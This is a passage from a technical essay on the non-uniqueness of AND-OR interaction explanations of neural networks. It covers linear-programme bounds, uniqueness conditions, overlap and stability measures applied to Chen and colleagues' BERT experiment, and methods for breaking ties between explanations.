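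The test can miss unfinished runs, as exclusive or shows. One run might return the AND-only list, with effects 1, 1 and −2, and another the OR-only list, with effects −1, −1 and 2. Each list has a loss of 4, and so does their average, although the lowest possible loss is 2. The test fails because each word's own effect is labelled AND in one list and OR in the other, so the opposite signs don't cancel in the average. If one adds each word's own AND and OR effects together before computing the losses, they do cancel, the average's loss falls to 2, and the test correctly shows that neither run had finished.

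### Computing the lowest loss exactly

A linear programme can settle the cases that averaging leaves open. It minimises a linear quantity under linear equations and inequalities, and standard solvers can find its exact minimum, up to rounding. Absolute values are not linear, but a well-known method replaces each effect with u − w, where u and w are both at least zero, and minimises the sum of all the u's and w's. At the minimum, at least one of each pair is zero, so the sum equals the sparsity loss. For ten words this gives 4,096 unknowns and 1,024 equations, one for each masked sample. The error terms add 1,024 bounded unknowns. The runs are tied if both their losses equal the solver's minimum. If the minimum is lower, the difference is the amount by which each run could still have reduced its loss.

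The solver can also supply a proof that no lower loss exists. The proof gives every masked sample a positive or negative weight so that, for each interaction, the weights of the samples it applies to add up to between −1 and 1. The weighted sum of the scores then can't exceed the loss of any exact list, because when each score is written as the sum of its effects, each effect is multiplied by its interaction's total weight, which is at most 1 in absolute value.

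The bound in terms of the full and blank inputs is the special case with weight 1 on the full input, −1 on the blank input and 0 elsewhere. For exclusive or, these weights give a bound of only 0. Better weights are 1 on each one-word sample and −1 on both the blank and full inputs. The totals are then 0 for each single word, −1 for the pair's AND interaction, 1 for its OR interaction and 0 for the constant, so the condition holds. The weighted sum of the scores is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2, so no exact explanation of exclusive or has a loss below 2.

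### When the lowest loss has only one explanation

Extracting interactions without error terms means minimising the sum of absolute values, or L1 norm, subject to an exact fit, a problem known as basis pursuit. The lasso is closely related, but balances the sum of absolute values against the error of the fit. In most uses of either method, ties are not a concern. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many, and that the solution is unique with probability 1 if the predictor values come from a continuous distribution. *The Geometry of Uniqueness, Sparsity and Clustering in Penalized Estimation* (2020) shows that basis pursuit and the lasso share the same uniqueness condition, and that the predictor tables that violate it form a negligible set.

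This reassurance doesn't carry over to AND-OR interactions. Their predictor table records which interactions apply to which masked samples. It consists of zeros and ones and is the same for every model, so nothing about it is random. Tibshirani names discrete predictors as the exception to his result, and the AND-OR table shows why. His sufficient condition, called general position, forbids any column from being a combination of a few others with coefficients that add up to 1. (The exact definition also covers columns with their signs reversed.) But the identity behind swaps can be rewritten as

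$$x_1\vee x_2=x_1+x_2-(x_1\wedge x_2)$$

and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every pair of words violates general position.

A violation makes ties possible without making them inevitable, so one also has to look at the scores. Zhang, Yin and Cheng (2012), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions of solution uniqueness in ℓ1 minimization*, give a test that is exact in both directions. In terms of interactions, with the two labels of each single word and of the empty set merged, a list at the minimum is the only one if and only if

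- none of its interactions is a combination of the others in the list, and
- there are weights on the masked samples whose totals are exactly 1 for the positive effects in the list, exactly −1 for the negative ones, and strictly between −1 and 1 for every interaction outside the list.

The weights for XOR pass the check. The pair's AND and OR interactions have totals of −1 and 1, which match their signs, and every other interaction has a total of 0. This confirms that the best list for XOR is unique.

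The additive function fails the test. The list with two separate word effects needs a total of 1 for each word, or 2 together. By the identity above, the totals for the pair's AND and OR interactions must also add up to 2, so they can't both be below 1. More generally, the test fails for any list in which two words have individual effects of the same sign, as the swap argument showed.

Without the merging, a word's OR label always has the same total as its AND label, so any list with a single-word effect would fail the test, even if the only choice left was which label to print.

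Tibshirani also shows what can be learned when the solution is not unique. He built a lasso problem with ten predictors, in which the fourth was the average of the second and third. One algorithm's solution used predictors 1 to 4, and another's used only 1 to 3. He then used linear programmes to find each predictor's lowest and highest coefficients across all the tied solutions.

| Predictor | Lowest coefficient | Highest coefficient |
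|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.893 | −0.893 |
| 2 | 0.246 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.623 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.247 |

Predictors 1 and 2 appear in every solution, so Tibshirani calls them indispensable. He calls predictors 3 and 4 dispensable because each is missing from at least one solution, but he checked that no solution omits both. A coefficient never has opposite signs in two solutions, and the averaging argument gives the same rule for interactions.

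The same calculation would work for an AND-OR explanation. One would fix the loss at its minimum, require an exact match, and find the smallest and largest possible value of each effect. For ten words, this takes about 4,000 linear programmes, two for each distinct function. An interaction whose range excludes zero belongs to every tied explanation. The function x_1 + x_2 has no such interaction, because each word's own effect, the pair's AND effect and the pair's OR effect all range from 0 to 1.

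Zhang, Yin and Cheng's theorem allows for errors only through a strictly convex penalty or limit, so it does not apply to error terms with fixed limits. *Solution Uniqueness of Convex Piecewise Affine Functions Based Optimization* (2017) covers this case, treating losses made of flat pieces, such as a sum of absolute values, under linear inequalities. Part of its uniqueness test is again a linear programme. With error terms, tied explanations can also use different errors and so reproduce slightly different scores.

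### Losses that do have separate minima

The sparsity loss is a proxy for the number of interactions in a list, and that number is not convex. For x_1 + x_2, the two shortest lists have two interactions each, and their average has four. Small changes to either short list can only add interactions, so the two lists are separate minima under this measure. Chen and colleagues' description would fit a method that minimised the count directly.

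Training a neural network usually involves a loss that isn't convex either, because the network multiplies its parameters together. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by w twice and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the squared error is

$$L(w)=(w^2-1)^2$$

This loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, but it is 1 at their average, w = 0. Averaging the two perfect solutions gives a network that always outputs zero. If we add a small term, 0.3w, both minima remain, but the loss is about 0.3 at the one near w = 1 and about −0.3 at the one near w = −1. Gradient descent with small steps from w = 2 stops at the worse minimum, and running it longer doesn't help, as it would with an unfinished extraction run. Training a sparse autoencoder also multiplies learned parameters together, so its loss isn't guaranteed to have a single valley.

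## How to measure the overlap, and what was found on BERT

When two runs on the same model and input return different lists, the size of the overlap depends heavily on how you measure it. For the function x_1 + x_2, four ordinary formulas give overlaps of 100%, 50%, 33% and −33% for the same pair of tied lists.

### Counting shared interactions

Let A and B be the sets of salient interactions from two runs, and let |A| be the number of interactions in A. The overlap share is the fraction of A that also occurs in B:

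$$\text{overlap share}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

Chen and colleagues use this formula. If the lists differ in length, the overlap share depends on which list one starts from. For example, if all ten interactions in one list also occur in a list of 100, the share is 100% for the shorter list and 10% for the longer one.

The Jaccard similarity avoids this problem by dividing by the number of interactions that occur in at least one of the lists:

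$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares interactions from different networks in this way. The Jaccard similarity is 1 only when the lists are identical. When both lists have the same length, an overlap share of s corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of s/(2 − s), so a 50% overlap is a Jaccard similarity of 33%, and a 20% overlap is 11%. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

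Neither formula uses the sizes of the effects. An interaction with an effect of 2 in one list and 0.1 in the other counts as fully shared if both effects pass the cut-off. When Cheng and colleagues compare the layers of a single network, they therefore also compute a shared strength for each interaction. This is the smaller of the two absolute effects if the signs agree, and zero if they don't.

Let M be the sum of the shared strengths, and let L_A and L_B be the sums of the absolute effects in the two lists. The strength-weighted Jaccard similarity is then

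$$J_w=\frac{M}{L_A+L_B-M}$$

Without a cut-off, L_A and L_B are simply the sparsity losses of the two runs, leaving out the empty set.

One exact list for x_1 + x_2 has two word effects of 1 each. A half-and-half mixture gives 0.5 to each word, 0.5 to the pair's AND interaction and 0.5 to the pair's OR interaction. The two word effects occur in both lists, so the overlap share is 2/2 for the first list and 2/4 for the mixture. The Jaccard similarity is 2/4. Each word has a shared strength of 0.5, so M is 1 and the weighted similarity is 1/(2 + 2 − 1), or 1/3.

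The mixture is the result of a swap of size 0.5. For a swap of size t between 0 and 1, the weighted similarity to the separate effects is (1 − t)/(1 + t), which falls smoothly from 1 to 0. The plain Jaccard similarity changes in two jumps instead. With a cut-off at 5% of the strongest effect, it drops from 1 to 1/2 at t ≈ 0.05 and from 1/2 to 0 at t ≈ 0.95, so a tiny change in t near either point can change the score by 1/2.

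### Correcting for chance

Two long lists will share some interactions even if both are random. If each list has k interactions drawn at random from m candidates, they share k²/m on average, so the chance overlap is k/m of each list. For example, two random lists of 100 out of 1,000 candidates share ten interactions on average.

Statisticians ran into the same problem in feature selection, where an algorithm picks a few useful predictors out of many. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, call such an algorithm unstable if a small change in the data greatly changes its choice. Their notion of stability also covers randomness inside the algorithm, which includes random starting values. They found no agreed way to measure stability, and *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020)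 reports at least 16 proposed measures.

Ludmila Kuncheva's consistency index is a common choice for lists of equal length. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives the formula, which in the present notation, with r shared interactions, is

$$I_C=\frac{rm-k^2}{k(m-k)}=\frac{s-c}{1-c},\qquad s=\frac{r}{k},\quad c=\frac{k}{m}$$

The right-hand form subtracts the chance overlap c from the overlap share s, then divides the difference by its largest possible value. Identical lists score 1, random lists score 0 on average, and lists that overlap less than expected by chance score below 0. With more than two runs, the overall score is the average of the index over all pairs. Kuncheva proposed treating an average above 0.5 as high stability.

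Kuncheva's index is undefined when the lists differ in length. Nogueira and colleagues' measure is defined for such lists, and for two lists it is Kuncheva's formula with k replaced by their average length. *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) lists the properties that Nogueira and colleagues' measure was designed to have. One is that the top score is possible only when all the lists are identical, which rules out the overlap share. Another is that the measure corrects for chance, which rules out the Jaccard similarity.

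If we merge the two labels of each single word, x_1 + x_2 has four candidates: the two single words, one AND interaction and one OR interaction. The separate effects and the half-and-half mixture contain three interactions on average and share two, so the corrected value is (2·4 − 3²)/(3·1) = −1/3. The value is negative because two random lists of three candidates would share 2.25 on average, slightly more than the two shared here.

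| Compared with the two separate effects | Overlap share, from each side | Jaccard | Weighted Jaccard | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of size 0.1 | 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.82 | −1/3 |
| Swap of size 0.5 (the mixture) | 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Full swap (AND plus OR of the pair) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The −1 in the bottom row is the lowest possible value. Tied explanations can overlap less than random lists do because a full swap replaces every interaction in a list with one the list didn't contain. Chance correction is meant for longer lists of candidates, and with only four, there are few possible scores between a good one and a bad one.

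### The experiment on BERT

Chen and colleagues seem to have been the first to measure how much the starting values change an AND-OR explanation. They took the two standard sizes of BERT, BERT-base and BERT-large, and trained them further on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled favourable or unfavourable. The models then classified 91.3% and 93.3% of the sentences correctly.

For each model, they extracted interactions twice from the same input, drawing new starting values for the γ parameters each time. They kept the 100 strongest AND interactions and the 100 strongest OR interactions from each run, then computed the share of overlap between the two runs for each type.

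| Model and type | Overlap share | Approximate Jaccard | Corrected, if ten variables | Corrected, if nine | Corrected, if eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, AND | 10.90% | 5.8% | 1.3% | −10.7% | −46.2% |
| BERT-base, OR | 16.18% | 8.8% | 7.1% | −4.2% | −37.6% |
| BERT-large, AND | 17.84% | 9.8% | 8.9% | −2.1% | −34.8% |
| BERT-large, OR | 20.90% | 11.7% | 12.3% | 1.7% | −29.8% |

Only the overlap shares come from Chen and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from them. The "only 21% overlap" they mention in their text is the highest of the four figures, which average 16.5%.

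The figures must be averages over many comparisons, although Chen and colleagues describe the test on "an input sentence". Each list has 100 entries, so a single comparison can only give a whole percentage. If all four averages cover the same number of comparisons, that number is at least 49, because no smaller number could produce all four figures after rounding. Chen and colleagues could well have used the same 200 SST-2 sentences as elsewhere in the paper.

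How far the overlap exceeds chance depends on the number of input variables. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, so two random lists of 100 would overlap by 9.8% on average. With nine variables the figure is 19.5%, and with eight it is 39.1%. Chen and colleagues used eight to ten variables in their experiments but don't give the number for this one. They drew ten words at random from SST-2 sentences with more than ten meaningful words, so sentences with fewer than ten such words have fewer variables.

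Most of the sentences probably had ten variables. Ties can push an overlap below chance, as the small example shows, but they seem very unlikely to push it this far below in lists of 100. But even a few short sentences can change how the lowest figure compares with chance. If 4% of the sentences had eight variables and the rest had ten, the average chance overlap would be 10.9%, the same as BERT-base's overlap for AND interactions.

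On the most favourable assumption, the corrected overlap is between about 1% and 12%, which is very low stability by Kuncheva's rule of thumb. BERT-large did better than BERT-base on both types, but two networks and one pair of runs per comparison are too few to conclude that larger models have more stable explanations.

Chen and colleagues give no loss values for this test, and the overlap figures by themselves can't distinguish tied explanations from unfinished runs.

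### Chance depends on the size of the sets

The correction above assumes that every set of words is equally likely to appear on the list. This is a poor assumption after a random start, because the starting values add most to the effects of large sets. There are fewer large sets than medium-sized ones, so two lists that are both skewed toward large sets will share more interactions by chance.

An extreme case shows how much this can matter. If two runs on ten variables stopped before their first step, and the model's own effects were negligible next to the random ones, the 100 strongest AND effects in each run would be distributed roughly as follows.

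| Order | Candidates | Expected in each top 100 | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 638 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 210 | 28.5 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 120 | 35.0 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 45 | 20.5 | 9.4 |
| 9 and 10 | 11 | 6.7 | 4.1 |

The lists would share about 28 interactions, nearly three times the 9.8 expected from random draws, and they would contain nothing but the noise of two different random starts. All four BERT figures are lower than 28%. An overlap somewhat above 9.8% is therefore no proof that the runs found any of the same structure in the model, since a common tilt towards large sets would have the same effect. (The optimiser does change the effects a great deal, so 28% isn't the right chance level for the BERT lists either. The right level depends on the orders of the interactions in them.)

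The overlap expected by chance is even higher if the lists favour small sets. If two lists both contain all ten single words, all 45 pairs and a random 45 of the 120 triples, they share about 72 interactions on average and never fewer than 55. The BERT lists can't have looked like this, so they must have lacked many of the single words and pairs, or at least had them in different places in the two runs.

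To allow for order, one counts the interactions of each order in both lists. If list A contains a_k of the m_k sets with k variables and list B contains b_k of them, the expected number in common is

$$\sum_k \frac{a_k\,b_k}{m_k}$$

This number, divided by the length of the list, replaces c in the corrected share. The calculation takes seconds once you have the lists, but Chen and colleagues don't give the orders for this test.

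Cheng and colleagues partly account for chance overlap in their comparisons between networks. They point out that n variables form as many sets of m as sets of n − m. Ten variables, for example, form 45 pairs and 45 sets of eight. If pairs overlap more than sets of eight, the number of candidates can't be the reason. But the overlap expected by chance also depends on how many interactions are selected. If 20 of the 45 pairs are salient in each list, random selection gives an overlap share of 44%. If only two of the 45 sets of eight are salient in each list, it gives 4%.

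### A cut-off that lets in noise

Chen and colleagues kept 100 interactions of each type, or 200 per run. That is more than the number of salient interactions most inputs seem to have. Cheng and colleagues used a cut-off of 5% of the strongest effect and found an average of about 22 salient interactions in images of handwritten digits and about 46 in small colour photographs, counting AND and OR together. Lou and colleagues report 50 to 150 for ten-word language-model prompts.

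If a list of 200 includes many effects close to zero, the ranking of those effects is mostly accidental. If two runs agreed on the 20 strongest AND interactions but filled the other 80 places at random from the remaining 1,004 sets, about six of the 80 would match. The overlap share would then be 26%, compared with 100% for the top 20.

The two runs shared on average 27 of 200 interactions for BERT-base and 39 of 200 for BERT-large. They could still agree well on the strongest interactions. If each sentence had only 20 or 30 important interactions, nearly all of them could be among those shared.

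However, Chen and colleagues also show the top five AND-OR interactions from two runs of BERT-large on one sentence, as an example of runs that learn different interactions. In that sentence, at least, the runs disagreed even about the top interactions. A single example doesn't show how common this is. Measuring the overlap share for the top 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 interactions would settle that question, but Chen and colleagues draw such a curve only for comparisons between different models, not between different starts of the same model.

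A cut-off relative to the strongest effect causes a different error. Suppose an interaction has an effect of 0.15 in both runs, but the strongest effect is 2 in one run and 4 in the other. With a 5% cut-off, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, so the interaction counts as salient in only the first run, even though its effect is the same in both. Zhang and colleagues' threshold avoids this error because it depends only on the model's scores, so it is the same for every run.

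The weighted similarity doesn't need a cut-off, but without one the small effects add up. If two runs on ten variables remove 99% of what the random starting values added, each list still contains random effects with a total size of about 107. That could easily exceed the total of the real effects, in which case the similarity would mostly reflect noise.

Two lists of random effects also have a weighted similarity above zero. If corresponding effects in the two lists are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, about half of the pairs have the same sign by chance, and the weighted similarity of two long lists is about 3 − 2√2, or 17%. The weighted score therefore needs its own chance level, which one can estimate by repeatedly shuffling the effects among sets of the same order and recomputing the score, a few hundred times in all.

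### Labels, signs and near misses

Chen and colleagues compare AND and OR interactions separately. If one run labels a single word's effect AND and the other labels it OR, the effect counts as a miss in both comparisons. With ten variables, there are ten such single-word effects. If all ten were strong and the two runs labelled them differently, this alone would lower each overlap share by ten percentage points, about the size of BERT-base's entire AND overlap share.

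The remedy is to add each word's AND and OR effects together before ranking the interactions. This gives ten variables 2,036 candidates, excluding the constant, and each run produces one list instead of separate AND and OR lists. Effects of opposite sign also cancel, so a word with an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of −1 correctly drops out of the list.

Chen and colleagues ignore the sign of an effect when they calculate the overlap share, so a set of words counts as shared even if it raises the score by 2 in one run and lowers it by 2 in the other. Lou and colleagues, who compare different models, require the signs to agree, which is also the better rule for comparing different starts. Half of all accidental matches between random effects have opposite signs, so with ten variables and lists of 100, this rule lowers the overlap expected by chance from 9.8% to 4.9%. Opposite signs are also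 worth reporting separately, because they prove that at least one run was unfinished.

Under all of these measures, a set that differs by one word is a complete miss. If one run reports an AND interaction for {raining, cats, and, dogs} and the other reports {raining, cats, dogs}, most readers would consider the explanations nearly the same. Feature selection has an equivalent problem with predictors that carry almost the same information. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several measures that give partial credit for similar features. Across all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, these measures all differed strongly from the measure that gives no partial credit. The only measure without a correction for chance also differed strongly from all the others.

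To apply this to interactions, one has to decide when two interactions are similar. It is better to compare the sets of masked samples in which they apply than to count the words they share, because the AND and the OR interaction of the same two words share all their words but apply in very different circumstances. A six-word sentence has 64 masked samples.

| Two interactions | Samples where each applies | Samples where both apply | Jaccard of the samples | Jaccard of the words |
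|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of {raining, cats, dogs} and AND of {raining, cats, and, dogs} | 8 and 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| AND of {cats, dogs} and OR of {cats, dogs} | 16 and 48 | 16 | 1/3 | 1 |

Partial credit makes the chance correction more important. Two sets of seven words chosen at random from the same ten always share at least four, so lists of large sets look similar under a word-based measure regardless of what the model has learned. It seems best to report the exact overlap first, with the partial-credit overlap next to it.

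### Later work

No one seems to have published a repetition of the experiment with different starting points, although researchers have kept extracting interactions this way for more than two years since. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) learns its splits by minimising the same loss. Its error terms reduce the effect of noise in the scores, but they don't make the explanation unique when several explanations tie. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* cites Chen and colleagues on the instability and responds by changing the loss so that one optimisation covers both the original and the pruned network. Lou and colleagues compare many pairs of language models but don't report the overlap for one model with two different starting points. Without that figure, it isn't clear how much of the difference between two models comes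 from the models rather than the starting points.

A repetition would take little compute, because every start can use the same stored scores. If each start takes 30 to 60 seconds per prompt, as in Lou and colleagues' work, 20 starts on each of 200 sentences would take 33 to 67 hours on one ordinary processor.

Twenty starts, unlike two, would also show whether the overlap between runs always consists of the same interactions. If every pair of runs shares 20% of its interactions, the same core may appear in all the runs, or each pair may share a different 20%. Counting the runs in which each interaction appears distinguishes these cases. An interaction found in all 20 runs has much better support than one found in four, even if the average overlap is the same.

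### What to report with an overlap figure

An overlap percentage means little without the following details.

- The number of input variables for each sample, and the number of candidate interactions after merging the labels of single words.
- The cut-off and the length of each list, with the overlap at several lengths if the cut-off is a fixed number.
- The formula, and whether a match requires the same sign.
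- The chance overlap, calculated from the orders of the interactions in the lists, and the corrected value.
- A strength-weighted similarity with its own chance level.
- The distribution of the starting values, the number of runs per input, the number of inputs, and how much the overlap varied among them.
- The loss of every run and the lowest possible loss for the same scores, which a linear programme can supply.

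For the BERT experiment, Chen and colleagues give the formula, the length of the lists and the distribution of the starting values. Their most serious omission is that they do not report the loss values. If both runs reached the lowest loss, an overlap of 11% to 21% would mean that the sparsity criterion does not determine most of the list. If they stopped well above it, the low overlap could disappear with a better optimiser.

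## Ways to force a single answer, and what each assumes

Choosing one of several tied explanations takes an extra rule. Researchers can restrict the interactions, fix the starting point, add a tie-breaker, bring in a second model, or give up on a single list and report ranges. The function x_1 + x_2 makes a good test case for each option, because its words act independently and all its ties lie along one swap. (The worked examples on small functions are again arithmetic from the definitions.)

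### Using only AND interactions

The simplest option is to drop the split and apply the AND formula to the model's own scores, which gives a unique list of interactions without any optimisation.

AND effects also have properties that a mixed list can lack. Li and Zhang list seven axioms that AND effects satisfy. Under the dummy axiom, a variable that adds the same amount whichever other variables are present has no interaction with any of them. Both words in x_1 + x_2 are such variables, so the AND-only list correctly gives them separate effects. The tied list with an AND effect and an OR effect for the pair violates the axiom.

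Keeping both types of interaction and requiring the dummy axiom would remove only some ties. A word that takes part in even one real interaction is not a dummy, so a swap can still change its individual effect.

AND-only extraction measures effects from the blank input, and OR-only extraction measures them from the full input, so choosing AND-only assumes that the blank input is the better reference point. The choice can reverse the sign of an effect. For exclusive or, each word's effect is 1 in the AND-only list but −1 in the OR-only list, because adding a word to the blank input raises the score, and so does deleting it from the full input.

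The main drawback of AND-only lists is their length, as in the sky detector example. On real networks, Chen and colleagues found that AND-only lists were less sparse and overlapped less between models than their AND-OR lists. However, their method optimises both models together, which would raise the overlap anyway.

AND-only lists can take much less computation for long inputs. Lou and colleagues point to the Sparse Möbius Transform, an algorithm whose computation grows in proportion to nK log n, instead of 2^n, if only K interactions matter. But K is large for a model with many OR-like rules.

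### Starting every run from zero

If every run starts from zero, as Li and Zhang's usually do, and the optimiser has no randomness, each run takes the same steps and produces the same list. Like fixing a random seed, this makes the result repeatable but doesn't remove the ties between lists.

The list can still change with the optimiser's settings. For x_1 + x_2, the zero start already has the lowest possible loss, but plain gradient descent doesn't stay there. The pair's AND and OR effects start at exactly zero, where the absolute value has no well-defined slope and software commonly uses 0. The other terms still have nonzero slopes, so the first update moves the parameters along the flat stretch. After a second, smaller correction, the run stops at a point that depends on the step size.

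| Step size | Effect of each word | AND effect of the pair | OR effect of the pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 |

With a step of 0.1, the pair's interactions come out stronger than the words' own effects. Two laboratories could both start from zero and reach the minimum, but still disagree about which interactions matter most.

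Starting γ at zero isn't neutral either, because it gives an even split only when v_and is defined as half the score plus γ. If v_and were defined as the whole score plus γ, and v_or as −γ, starting at zero would mean starting from the AND-only list.

Even so, starting from zero takes no extra work and is a sensible default, as long as nobody treats perfect agreement between repeated runs as evidence that the explanation is unique.

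### Adding a small squared penalty

A squared penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared effects to the sparsity loss, where λ is a small positive number. Statisticians call this combination the elastic net. If two different lists of effects have the same combined loss, their average has a lower one, so they can't both be at the minimum. The answer is therefore unique, and a finished run gives the same answer from any starting values.

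For x_1 + x_2, a swap of size t leaves an effect of 1 − t for each word. The squared penalty is lowest when a word's effect is divided equally between its AND and OR labels, which gives a sum of squares of

$$4\left(\frac{1-t}{2}\right)^2+2t^2=(1-t)^2+2t^2$$

The minimum is at t = 1/3, where all six effects (the AND and OR effects of each word and of the pair) equal 1/3. This answer is unique, but it blends the rival readings. It also depends on whether the researcher first merges each word's AND and OR effects into one. If so, the minimum moves to t = 1/2, with four effects of 1/2.

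A squared penalty assumes that the most evenly spread of the tied lists is best, which works against the purpose of a sparsity loss. If ten words each add 1 to the score, the shortest lists have ten interactions, but the squared penalty selects a list of 110, each with an effect of 1/11. These are the AND and OR labels of all ten words and the AND and OR interactions of all 45 pairs. A cut-off relative to the strongest effect keeps all 110, and a top-100 rule drops ten arbitrarily.

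### Purifying the effects

The purification method of Lengerich and colleagues uses the functional ANOVA, which splits a function into a sum of a constant, a main effect for each variable, an interaction for each pair, and so on. Every effect must average to zero over each of its own variables. These averages depend on how common each input is, so the researcher has to specify a data distribution.

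An AND of two words shows how the procedure works. Suppose all four combinations of masked and present words are equally common. The interaction starts as this table:

| | Word 2 masked | Word 2 present |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 masked | 0 | 0 |
| Word 1 present | 0 | 1 |

1. Average each row, which gives 0 and 1/2. Subtract these averages from the rows and add them to word 1's main effect. The rows are now (0, 0) and (−1/2, 1/2).
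2. Average each column, which gives −1/4 and 1/4. Subtract these averages from the columns and add them to word 2's main effect. The rows are now (1/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 1/4).
3. Every row and column of the interaction now averages zero. Move the average of word 1's main effect, which is 1/4, into the constant.

Each step subtracts a number in one place and adds it in another, so the model's output never changes. If the model has interactions larger than pairs, the procedure starts with the largest sets and works down, moving averages from triples into pairs, pairs into main effects, and main effects into the constant. If the inputs aren't equally common, it uses weighted averages and may need several passes. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the procedure always converges, and in their simulations almost all the movement happened in the first pass.

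All the tied lists for x_1 + x_2 give the same purified result, in which each word adds 1 and the pair has no interaction. This result depends only on the function and the distribution, so one can compute it directly from the 2^n scores and skip the split.

However, a different distribution gives a different answer. If each word is present with probability p, independently of the other, the AND of the two words becomes

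$$x_1x_2=p^2+p\,(x_1-p)+p\,(x_2-p)+(x_1-p)(x_2-p)$$

The last term is the interaction. The more often the words are present, the more of the output's variance the main effects explain.

| Probability that a word is present | Main effect of revealing one word | Share of the variance due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |

As p approaches 0, the words' main effects vanish, and only the AND interaction remains, as in an AND-only list. As p approaches 1, the result approaches the OR-only list. So choosing between those lists also means choosing which inputs count as typical.

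Lengerich and colleagues consider the true data distribution the correct one but note that researchers seldom know it. They compared three estimates: equal weights, observed frequencies, and a mixture of the two. The choice of distribution considerably changed the strength of the main effects in models trained to imitate COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and that informs bail decisions. In intensive-care data, it also changed the shape of the curve relating blood urea nitrogen to estimated mortality risk.

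For masked inputs, it's harder to say what the true distribution would be. People don't normally write sentences with blanks in them, so the natural data put almost all the weight on the full input. The obvious alternative is to weight all masked samples equally, which for a ten-word sentence puts about two thirds of the weight on samples with four to six words present. I don't see why sentences with about half their words missing should define what is typical.

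Purification fixes some plainly wrong readings. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, a problem that disappeared after purification.

The computation can require a lot of work when features have many possible values. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) limits its analysis to interactions of up to three features because the tables for four or more become very large. This problem doesn't arise when each feature is a word that is either masked or present, since even a ten-word table has only 1,024 entries.

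For AND-OR explanations, the bigger drawback of purification is that it makes them less concise. With equal weights, it splits a single AND effect of 1 for {raining, cats, and, dogs} into 16 terms: a constant, four main effects, six pairs, four triples and one set of four. Each term moves the score up or down by 1/16. Purification is therefore a poor way to find an idiom, though it is a good way to measure how much of a model is additive.

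### Extracting interactions from several models together

Chen and colleagues respond to the disagreement between runs by jointly explaining several models trained for the same task. They assume that an interaction found in different models is more faithful than one found in a single model.

Their loss compares the models set by set. One can picture a table with a row for each AND or OR interaction and a column for each model. The row-maximum loss takes the largest absolute effect in each row and adds up these maxima:

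$$L_{\max}=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big[\max_i|I^{(i)}_{\text{and}}(S)|+\max_i|I^{(i)}_{\text{or}}(S)|\Big]$$

Here i runs over the models. If two models have effects of 2 and 1.5 for the same set, that set's row adds 2 to the loss. If the effects belong to different sets, they add 3.5 in total. Minimising the loss therefore favours splits that place the models' effects in the same rows. The maximum ignores signs, so effects of 2 and −2 also count as a match.

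The row maximum has a loophole: any effect smaller than the largest in its row is free. Chen and colleagues close it by adding α times the ordinary sparsity loss of all the models, with α between 0 and 1:

$$L=L_{\max}+\alpha\sum_i\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big[|I^{(i)}_{\text{and}}(S)|+|I^{(i)}_{\text{or}}(S)|\Big]$$

They also split each γ into a part that all the models share and a part specific to one model. This split assumes further that well-trained models divide their outputs between AND and OR in similar ways. The model-specific part is limited to half the average gap between the scores of the full and the blank input. This limit is quite loose, because a shift of half a score is enough to turn an even split into an all-AND or all-OR one.

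With this loss, a model's explanation can depend on the model it is paired with. Suppose the first model is x_1 + x_2 and α > 0.

| Second model | Best list for the first model |
|---|---|
| Responds when either word is present | An AND effect and an OR effect of the pair |
| Responds only to the first word | Two separate word effects |
| Identical to the first | Any of the tied lists, as long as both models have the same one |

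In the top row, the second model's only interaction is the OR of the pair. The first model can therefore have an OR effect for that pair without raising the row maximum, so the AND-plus-OR list has the lowest penalty. In the middle row, the second model instead allows the first to have a separate effect for the first word without raising the row maximum. The first model's scores are the same in both cases.

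This example also shows the purpose of α. If α is zero in the top row, the second model's single OR effect of 1 can turn into four effects of size 0.5 while the joint loss stays at 2, but any positive α rules this out.

The bottom row shows that the joint loss doesn't remove ties. Two identical models always get matching lists within a run, but a second run can give both of them a completely different list.

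Chen and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of models: BERT-base and BERT-large, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and two image classifiers that recognise the handwritten digit 3. In every pair, the models shared more of their strongest interactions than they did with the ordinary sparsity loss, but the lists of interactions were slightly less sparse. The models were more likely to share interactions among few variables than among many. Raising α from 0 to 1 for the BERT models reduced the sharing but barely changed the sparsity, so the loophole may matter little in practice. Extraction took 27 to 47 seconds per input for a pair of models.

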